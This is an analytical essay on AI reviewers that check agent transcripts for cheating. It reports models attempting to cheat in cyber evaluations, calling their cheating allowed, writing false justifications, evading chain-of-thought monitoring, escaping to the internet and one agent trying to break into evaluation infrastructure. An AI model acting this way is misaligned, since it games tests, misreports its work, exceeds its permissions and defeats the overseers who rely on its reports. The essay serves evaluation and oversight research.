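*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI research agents can locate where cheating occurred, and finds that current agents can't do this well enough. Locating cheating is a stricter test than deciding whether a transcript contains any, so the finding isn't directly comparable with METR's results. It still suggests that people should check the messages a reviewer cites as well as its verdict.

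### When people change their criteria

All these tests treat the human labels as correct, but people often change their minds about what they are looking for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift". The study observed people using EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks of language model output. As participants graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and changed which ones they used. They also had trouble judging some criteria by eye, such as whether a text was under a word limit.

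Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of refusal after seeing their AI reviewer's results. If a person changes a definition halfway through labelling, an AI reviewer that applies the final definition throughout will appear to make mistakes on the early transcripts, because their labels follow the old definition.

Evaluators shouldn't try to prevent such changes, because reading examples is how they arrive at a sensible definition. They can instead treat the first round of labelling as practice. Once the definition has settled, people can correct the early labels and then label a fresh set of transcripts under fixed rules. If they still want to change the rules during that second round, the rubric wasn't ready for testing.

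### Why new models need new tests

A validation result applies to a particular reviewer model with a particular prompt. Kezendirane gave the same 60 transcripts to the small Llama model and to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using two prompts. One prompt listed the two actions that counted as manipulation. The other defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. Llama caught 13 of the 14 manipulation attempts with the list but only 4 with the general definition, while Gemini caught 6 with the list and 9 with the definition. The sample is small, but the results changed in opposite directions, so an evaluator who replaces the reviewer model can't assume that the old prompt will still work.

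A suspicion-score cutoff that works for one AI reviewer may not work for another. Quan and colleagues used the same cutoff for all their reviewers. GPT-5 Nano, which tended to give higher scores than the others, wrongly flagged 35% of innocent examples, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 2%.

A new model may also cheat in ways the validation set doesn't include. In CAISI's Cybench results, only o3 and GPT-5 passed tasks by finding solutions online. A validation set made from the other models' successful attempts would have contained no examples of this, so evaluators could not have used it to measure how well a reviewer detects this cheating.

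Kezendirane tested this situation with 25 scripted transcripts in which the agent raised its share of completed orders by adding extra, easy orders to its list and completing them. No prompt mentioned this trick. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but did not flag any of the transcripts, even when given the general definition of manipulation. Llama flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar but honest transcripts. However, its explanations described actions that had never happened. Its success was therefore probably luck and might not carry over to other transcripts, although someone who looked only at the labels would think Llama was the better reviewer.

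### Two audits of Cybench

A later audit can also suggest that an earlier review missed cases. CAISI's 2025 review, which NIST published, counted four Cybench transcripts in which a model passed by looking up the answer. An audit in 2026 found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs used public solutions.

The two audits covered different runs, so comparing them doesn't show that CAISI's review found only a quarter of the cases. The models, the number of attempts and the agents' access to the internet can all change how often cheating occurs. The rates also have different denominators. The 3.4% rate is 16 of 464 successful runs, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all transcripts, including failures.

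To estimate how many cases one review missed, evaluators would have to run a second review on the same transcripts. Suppose review A finds 20 cases, review B finds 16, and eight cases appear in both lists. B found eight of A's 20 cases, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all cases (its recall). If so, the total is about 40, and A found half of them. This estimate assumes that the reviews miss cases for unrelated reasons. If both tend to miss the same difficult cases, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

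### Does every reviewer need another reviewer?

A more general objection to using AI models to check evaluations is that evaluators can't trust the reviewer without testing it, just as they can't trust an agent's score without a reviewer, and the test may need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the reviewer has an easier job than the agent. A model that can't act coherently over thousands of steps may still be able to recognise a specific behaviour in a limited amount of text. The reviewer also reads a transcript only a few times, so the check costs less than running many more attempts.

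The MALT results support this reply for some kinds of cheating, particularly those that leave traces in the code. Kezendirane's study suggests that skill at the task still matters. Gemini completed nine of ten simple versions of the order-matching task and was a fairly good reviewer, while the Llama model completed two of ten and was a poor one. The models differ in many other ways, so this single comparison can't show that skill at the task caused the difference in reviewing. A clearer limit is that noticing a behaviour nobody has anticipated is harder than looking for one the rubric describes. When Gemini reviewed the padded lists, it read the transcript accurately but did not identify the behaviour as cheating.

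Reviewing can go wrong even when it is easy, so the reviewer's work also has to be checked. In practice, the chain of checks is short because each check covers less material and the last one doesn't depend on a model's opinion. For example, an AI model reads 10,000 transcripts, people label a few hundred of them, and other people relabel some of those. Where possible, a mechanical test that anyone can repeat with the same result can replace human opinion too. Kezendirane replayed each agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment, undid the suspected manipulation, and checked whether the score fell.

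Many questions, such as whether an agent gave up too early, have no such test. For these, human judgement is the final check, and if people often disagree, evaluators can't measure the AI reviewer's accuracy precisely.

Kirgis and colleagues also assume in their reply that the transcript contains enough evidence for a decision. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a small test in which a model was given the task description, the transcript and the original result. By majority vote over three trials, the model missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the transcripts without any, which is worse than chance. The correct labels were based partly on the grader's source code and the environment's configuration, which the model was not given.

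## What the transcript does not show

The missing information in the BenchShield test was easy to identify, but other gaps are harder to notice because a transcript can look complete when part of the record is missing. A more capable AI reviewer doesn't solve this, since it can only classify what it receives.

### Gaps in the record

An agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that provides the model. Kirgis and colleagues note that this can make it hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. In one evaluation they cite, instructions about when to decline a question conflicted with the scaffold's prompts, and accuracy fell. A reviewer that had only the benchmark's instructions would blame the agent for the lower accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a reviewer may be able to judge what an agent can do from its steps alone, but also needs every instruction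 and constraint to decide whether it cheated.

A transcript can also omit the user's permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer was given the model's input and reasoning and had to judge whether the model had the user's consent to act. Some of the reviewer's judgments were wrong because the user had given approval in a later message that the reviewer couldn't see.

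Developers don't always let outside evaluators read a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, measured how often GPT-6 Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo couldn't read the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. At the same reasoning setting, the rates were 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo could not tell whether the increase began with Sol or with Astra.

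When evaluators have only a summary of the reasoning, they may take it for the model's own words. Willison reproduces a diagram from UK AISI's technical paper on its July incident, with a passage of model reasoning labelled "summarised". A summary can leave out a doubt the model expressed, or present one of several options as a settled plan. A reviewer trying to decide whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule would then be judging the summary's wording.

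Tool output can be too long to keep in full. If the scaffold shortens it before the agent sees it, the transcript still shows what the agent saw, but if the logging software shortens it afterwards, the reviewer sees less than the agent did. Suppose an agent prints a 5,000-line file with the answer on line 3,000 and then submits that answer, but the log keeps only the first and last hundred lines of the file. A reviewer could conclude that the agent had solved the task, or had remembered the solution from training, when it had read the answer in the file.

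A transcript shows the command an agent ran and the text that came back, but not everything the command did. For example, a software installer may contact other machines or change files but return only one line confirming success, which looks routine to a reviewer.

Finally, the transcript may not include the grader's decision. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the grader's input, rubric and verdict with the agent's submission. They cite a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Without the grader's record, a reviewer would see a failed attempt and look for the agent's mistake. If the grader is a model, running it again may not reproduce the original verdict.

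### Counting attempts to cheat

Some of these gaps affected UK AISI's July 2026 study of cheating. The institute used an AI reviewer to search five models' transcripts from its cyber evaluations for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The reviewer read the models' reasoning and actions, and labelled whole transcripts and individual actions. UK AISI revised the reviewer several times to reduce false flags, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed.

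UK AISI shows the rates for each model in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* give the same figures:

| Model | Share of 475 runs with an attempt to cheat | Full reasoning available to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | Yes |
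| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | Yes, but the model often wrote none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | Yes |

These percentages correspond to 261 of 2,375 runs. UK AISI calls them lower bounds because the reviewer may have missed some attempts. If the reviewer caught 80% of attempts, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 17.6%.

However, they are lower bounds only if nearly all the flags were correct, and UK AISI doesn't say that people confirmed each one. If the reviewer had flagged 5% of innocent runs, the rate METR accepted in its MALT tests, about 23 of the 37 runs flagged for Mythos Preview would have been false alarms. UK AISI's revisions probably reduced the error rate, but its post gives no figure for false flags or missed cases.

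The ranking is also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 differ by only six runs, which could easily be chance. The reviewer had less reasoning to read for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it may have missed more of their attempts. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and thinks the details of training matter more, but five models are too few to settle that.

None of these percentages measures how often cheating worked. UK AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. It counts cheating as successful only if it isn't caught, so a pass that a reader identified as cheating would be a success by CAISI's definition but not by UK AISI's. UK AISI's statement can't rule out cheating that left no sign in the transcripts its staff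 read.

### Asking the model what it did

Evaluators might ask the agent whether it did anything prohibited or suspicious, to learn what the transcript leaves out. When UK AISI tried this, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had attempted, and they described the conduct as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often said it was allowed. UK AISI suggests that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

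Readers can use a model's admission of cheating to decide where to look, but a denial is weak evidence that the model did not cheat. The experiment also covered only cheating that the AI reviewer had detected, and models may be more or less candid about attempts the reviewer missed.

The chain of thought has an advantage over a later answer because the model writes it while working. But UK AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating there either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides for each action how much to write. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, its reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action. A reviewer that relied on the reasoning beside each action would have missed all of these cases.

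When a model does write about an action, its reasoning can show what it understood. UK AISI found cases where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. That is much better evidence that the model knowingly broke the rules than the action alone. If the model never mentions cheating, that is weaker evidence that it didn't know.

A model's reasoning can also give a false explanation of its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Models that Anthropic rewarded for choosing wrong answers suggested by the hints often wrote false justifications for those answers.

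Counting how often a model mentions a hint may make its reasoning look less faithful than it is. Exame reports work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, other measures rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher studying how models reason, but less so for a reviewer looking for cheating, who needs to recognise the hint's influence from the text.

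### How useful the reasoning was by the end of 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that models were poor at changing their written reasoning on request. This is reassuring because a model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning probably can't hide much there.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the same kind of test. Each task combined a question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI found that in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was about history. It described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then gave the right answer.

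OpenAI also tested how well an AI reviewer could tell what Astra had done from its reasoning, its actions, or both. Astra was generally harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at similar lengths, from its reasoning and from the full record. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and the difference narrowed when its reasoning was longer. Wording also mattered in some tests. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint.

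Astra's actions alone were easier to interpret than Sol's in these tests, though OpenAI attributes part of that result to errors by the reviewer. Actions alone are often enough to reveal highly destructive behavior, but they are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, as METR had also found on MALT. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. So the harder the task, the more a reviewer can still expect to find in the chain of thought. But Astra can complete some tasks with no written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task that Astra completes half the time this way, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the available tasks. It is probably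 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. UK AISI's estimate, based only on maths, is 30 minutes. An earlier forecast using data up to April 2026 expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

The trend may continue. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models which predict text better in early training can also do more without written reasoning. Later training, either by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) or on text from other models, can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, but acknowledges that these two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several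 properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in its pre-release tests.

Showing a reviewer the model's reasoning can even make it miss more violations. Exame reports a simulation by UK AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed transcripts where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI, which published the result, doesn't give the number of transcripts or explain why the reviewer missed more. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions did not. Evaluators can run the reviewer both ways and have people read everything that either run flags. In the simulation, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations but raised more false alarms.

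Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote after Astra's release that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reports. That seems right for explaining why a model acted, but evaluators can establish what it did using records that don't depend on the model's words.

### Records kept outside the transcript

A record of this kind, covering network traffic, first alerted UK AISI to its July 2026 incident. The staff running the evaluation began examining the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched all 122 transcripts with automated tools and had experts read them. According to UK AISI's incident report, agents had taken unsanctioned action in ten runs. These were nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

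The activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before the alarm. Staff could see from the network record that something was wrong and which system to examine, but they needed the transcripts to learn what the agents had been trying to do and to find the other cases. UK AISI acknowledges that the alarm came from general security monitoring, because there was no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. It has since started adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

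The ten runs were also connected, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. A reviewer who read only a later transcript could have mistaken this material for part of the task. To find out where it came from, reviewers have to compare the transcripts with one another and with records from the outside services involved.

OpenAI has tried combining several kinds of evidence while a model is still running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, then has other models examine its reasoning, tool use and full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, and more than 30 hours before the original breach. A real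 case from September is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran the replay. In the September case, the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

For an evaluator checking a finished run, three records can confirm or contradict the transcript:

| Record | What it can establish | What it can leave open |
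|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which outside addresses a machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent | What encrypted traffic contained, and why the agent sent it |
| Copies of the file system before and after the run | Whether the agent changed the tests, the scoring program or other protected files | Files the agent only read, or created and deleted during the run |
| The grader's input and output | What the agent submitted, which checks ran, and why the attempt passed or failed | How the agent arrived at its submission |

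If an agent claims that it wrote its own solution, the network record may show that it first downloaded one. If an agent seems to tamper with a test in the transcript, the file copies can show whether the change took effect. The network record can also clear an agent that a reviewer wrongly suspects of looking up an answer, by showing that it never went online.

To make these comparisons, evaluators have to label every record with the attempt it belongs to and keep the clocks consistent. They can then also start from an outside event and look for the transcript that should explain it. METR did this when it traced messages from the Hugging Face agents' board to their transcripts. A message with no match would have pointed to a missing transcript.

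Evaluators also have to store these records where the agent can't change them. In a separate case from UK AISI's cheating study, a configuration error made a task impossible, and the agent tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service. A security alert exposed the attempt. UK AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

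## When the reviewer resembles the model it reviews

The reviewer that reads these records may be an AI model closely related to the agent. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, agents based on an OpenAI model did most of the reading about other OpenAI agents. Such a reviewer can err in the agent's favour for several reasons. It may rate its own output too highly. The agent may have learned from the reviewer's text, and so produce work the reviewer tends to rate highly. Both models may also be prone to the same mistake, so that the reviewer takes the agent's error for a correct step.

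Researchers have mostly studied these problems in "judges", models that grade or compare short answers. Searching 800 messages for signs of cheating is a different task, so the results show which problems to expect in a transcript review, but not how large they will be.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A model that picks its own answer over a rival's may be biased, or its answer may simply be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate these explanations. Each judge saw a request with two answers, its own and another model's, in both orders, and chose the better one. Three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) judged the same pairs, and their combined verdict served as the standard:

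bias = the judge's win rate according to itself − its win rate according to the outside models

On 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to a chatbot, small models were heavily biased and large ones hardly at all. The bias was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself, giving itself a win rate of 52.3% when the outside models gave it 54.5%. Comparing its score only with the 50.0% it received from its rival, Llama-3.1-70B, would have wrongly suggested mild favouritism.

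The outside models used as the standard agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 requests, so a measured bias of two points could easily come from those models' errors.

The design also doesn't rule out that a judge is unable to recognise the right answer to a question it can't answer itself, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues reran four earlier studies with a control for this. Wherever the judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model and measured how much the judge's vote changed. The four studies included the one by Chen and colleagues and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which distinguishes harmful self-preference from cases where the judge's answer really is better.

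On average, the judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference varied. On MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better answer, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 rated its own inferior news summaries lower than other models' inferior ones.

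Those models are old, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove differences in writing style, the study had the models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing anything. Each model then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one.

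Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. GPT-5.5 gave its own an average of 5.78 and the others 4.92. But most other judges also rated the strong selectors highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, though the ten judges varied considerably in how they treated their own work.

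In a second experiment, a label told each judge that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". The label was false half of the time. Selections labeled "your own" scored about 0.4 points higher, and their actual source made almost no difference. All ten judges showed the effect. An evaluator can easily avoid it by removing model names from a transcript before the review, including any in the agent's instructions.

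*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a less comforting result on questions with definite answers. The judge models decided whether code would pass each of a set of tests, and the researchers knew the true outcome. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss the failure if it had written the code itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code.

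A judge that overlooks 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' would have a ratio of 20, so the ratio doesn't show that GPT-5 missed most of its own failures. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty and judge quality, but the ratio itself compares GPT-5's failures with those of often much weaker models, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot. GPT-5 may also have missed the faults in its code for the same reason it wrote them. On a second set of objective checks, of instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratio was above 1 for nearly all the judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

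The two 2026 studies are compatible. Chae and colleagues used a task with no right answer and no writing style, and found that recent models did not favour their own work on average. Pombal and colleagues found that models were worse at detecting their own failures. The second result matters more here because a transcript reviewer's job is to detect failures, even if favouritism isn't the cause.

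Using a different model from the same developer may not be enough. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open-weight models, with no model judging its own answers. They had different judges assess the same answers. A family's answers received 55.1% support from the judge in the same family and 48.3% from the others, a difference of 6.7 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Controlling for human preferences didn't reduce the difference. Familiarity may explain part of it, since judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this cut the family effect by 61%.

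### When the agent has learned from the reviewer

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. If the model that wrote the text later judges the trained model, it may reward habits that the trained model learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) set up this situation deliberately in *Preference Leakage*.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The trained copies, called students, answered questions from two benchmarks. The three models that had written the training answers then compared the students' answers in pairs and judged which were better.

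Their preference leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge's student 40%, the average for each student is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two judges were equally biased and the students equally good, each judge would have preferred its own student in about 62% of the comparisons. For the Qwen students of the same two models, the score was 27.9%. But for GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were close to zero with both kinds of student. This could mean that neither judge was biased, or that both favored the same features, because the score measures the difference between two judges and can't detect a bias they share.

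The effect shrank as the judge became less closely related to the model that had written the training data:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

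The judges did not need to recognise their students' answers to favour them. They did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers, although a small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing.

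This suggests that leakage is a small problem in transcript review when the reviewer looks for an event, such as the agent downloading the solution, and a larger one when it judges whether the agent tried hard enough. Evaluators usually can't check for leakage directly because most developers don't disclose their training data. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends keeping one family of models for evaluation only, but warns that overlapping training data may still leave some bias.

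### Making the same mistakes

A judge with no preference will still approve a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

The first step was to measure how alike two models' mistakes are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. The similarity measure, like Cohen's kappa, counts only the agreement above that level, as a share of the maximum possible agreement above it. If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

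Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar the models were. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

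Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation arises because weak models are both less accurate and less similar to a strong judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be lower for larger judges. The study can't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, but a simple explanation is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would make the same mistake. These judges had to rely on their own knowledge. Giving the reviewer the official solution, as CAISI does, could correct such mistakes.

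The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in separate data. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The two models have no publicly stated connection, so an evaluator who chose one to check the other would have had no reason to expect their errors to match.

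When an agent cheats, a reviewer that resembles it may misunderstand the rules in the same way. UK AISI found that models often described their own cheating as allowed. A reviewer that learned to interpret instructions as those models do could follow every step of the transcript and find nothing wrong.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the cheating in a set of transcripts, and people check everything that either one flags. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If each misses a share p, and their misses have a correlation r, the formula is

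share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%, of the errors. The second reviewer then catches two fifths of the errors the first one misses, instead of the four fifths it would catch if their misses were independent.

*SynthAVE* (2026) provides realistic values for the correlation, though from judges that checked product descriptions for online shops. It reports an average correlation between judges' errors of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If misses in transcript review were related to the same degree, the results would be:

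| Correlation between misses | Cheating that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 4.0% |
| 0.34 (different families) | 9.4% |
| 0.53 (same family) | 12.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 20.0% |

Choosing the second reviewer from another family helps, but most of the gap between the theoretical 4% and the same-family figure remains.

Correlation between two reviewers' errors also makes the pair look better than it is when evaluators use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose there are 100 cases of cheating and each reviewer finds 80. At a correlation of 0.5, the two lists share 72 cases, and together the reviewers find 88. The overlap method gives an estimated total of 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89, so the evaluators would conclude that the reviewers missed about one case when they missed 12.

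Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry the same information:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

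In this formula, k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The denominator is the correction survey statisticians use for correlated samples, and it also applies to repeated attempts at one task. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the result above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When they all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On a second dataset the panel did clearly worse, scoring 77.7% against the best judge's 84.2%. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, on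 a different task in which judges chose between two answers.

Other panels gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt did not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

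The panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* was worth only 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. The Colombian result suggests a better way to use a panel when looking for rare cheating, which is to have people check every transcript that any reviewer flags. In a majority vote, a model that is alone in noticing the cheating is outvoted. Checking every flagged transcript means more false alarms, but correlation between the reviewers' errors reduces the number somewhat. Two reviewers that each wrongly flag 5% of 10,000 innocent transcripts would produce 975 false alarms if their errors were unrelated, and about 740 at a correlation of 0.5.

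### Shared error and deliberate leniency

A related reviewer could also recognise that an agent had cheated but still report the transcript as clean. This would be a different failure from a shared mistake, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

The studies of self-preference, leakage and similarity all measured wrong or inflated verdicts, but none showed that a judge had recognised a violation and then concealed it. The teachers couldn't tell which answers came from their own students. The closest result is from the "your own" label, which showed that a judge's belief about authorship can raise a score. But the judges in that experiment were scoring story elements, so they had no violation to hide.

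A high rate of missed violations isn't evidence that a reviewer is lenient toward a related model. GPT-6.2 Astra missed about half of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read that model's reasoning, but it may have accepted a bad justification, as an unrelated reviewer might. An evaluator would have to give the same transcripts to an equally capable reviewer from another developer to find out whether the relationship mattered.

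An answer key or a clearer rule can correct a mistake that the reviewer shares with the model, but neither would help if the reviewer withheld what it had found. To test for withholding, evaluators need transcripts with known violations, some from related models and some from unrelated ones, mixed in with the ordinary work and without labels. If the reviewer correctly describes a violation in its reasoning but doesn't report it, that would be much stronger evidence of leniency than if it had failed to notice the violation.

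### Choosing a reviewer

Despite these problems, a related model may be the best reviewer available. It can read in hours what would take people years, and it can follow expert work that many human readers can't. In METR's tests on MALT, GPT-5 was the best reviewer overall, so an evaluator who refused to use an OpenAI model to review OpenAI's agents would have had to use a weaker one.

Whether to use a reviewer from another developer depends on how much worse the related reviewer does on its own developer's agents. Suppose the strongest reviewer catches 90% of cheating by unrelated agents but only 80% by agents from its own developer, and the best outside reviewer catches 70%. Replacing the strongest reviewer with the outside one raises the share of missed cases from 20% to 30%. Using both, with a correlation of 0.34 between their misses, lowers it to about 12%. Pombal and colleagues found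 something similar with a committee of judges from five model families. The committee reduced self-preference but didn't remove it, and including strong judges mattered more than including a variety of families.

A reviewer that finds most cheating can still be unsuitable for comparing developers if it misses more of the cheating by a related agent. If two agents each cheat in 10% of their runs, a reviewer that catches 90% of the unrelated agent's cheating and 80% of its relative's would report rates of 9% and 8%, wrongly ranking its relative ahead. A weaker reviewer from a third developer could give a fairer comparison, provided it misses the same share of both agents' cheating.

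Evaluators can estimate these differences by having different reviewers judge the same human-labelled transcripts, as Awuni and colleagues did. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a grader's biases together with the result the evaluator wants to measure. Its inputs can include the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's length.

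Readers of a published score can judge this only if they know which model did the checking, and evaluators don't always name it. METR named the OpenAI model behind its analysis agents. OpenAI named GPT-5 as the model that probed others for memorised solutions in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's changelog for FrontierMath doesn't name the model that reviewed the problems. If that model also appears in the rankings, it may have missed errors in the answer keys that matched its own mistakes.

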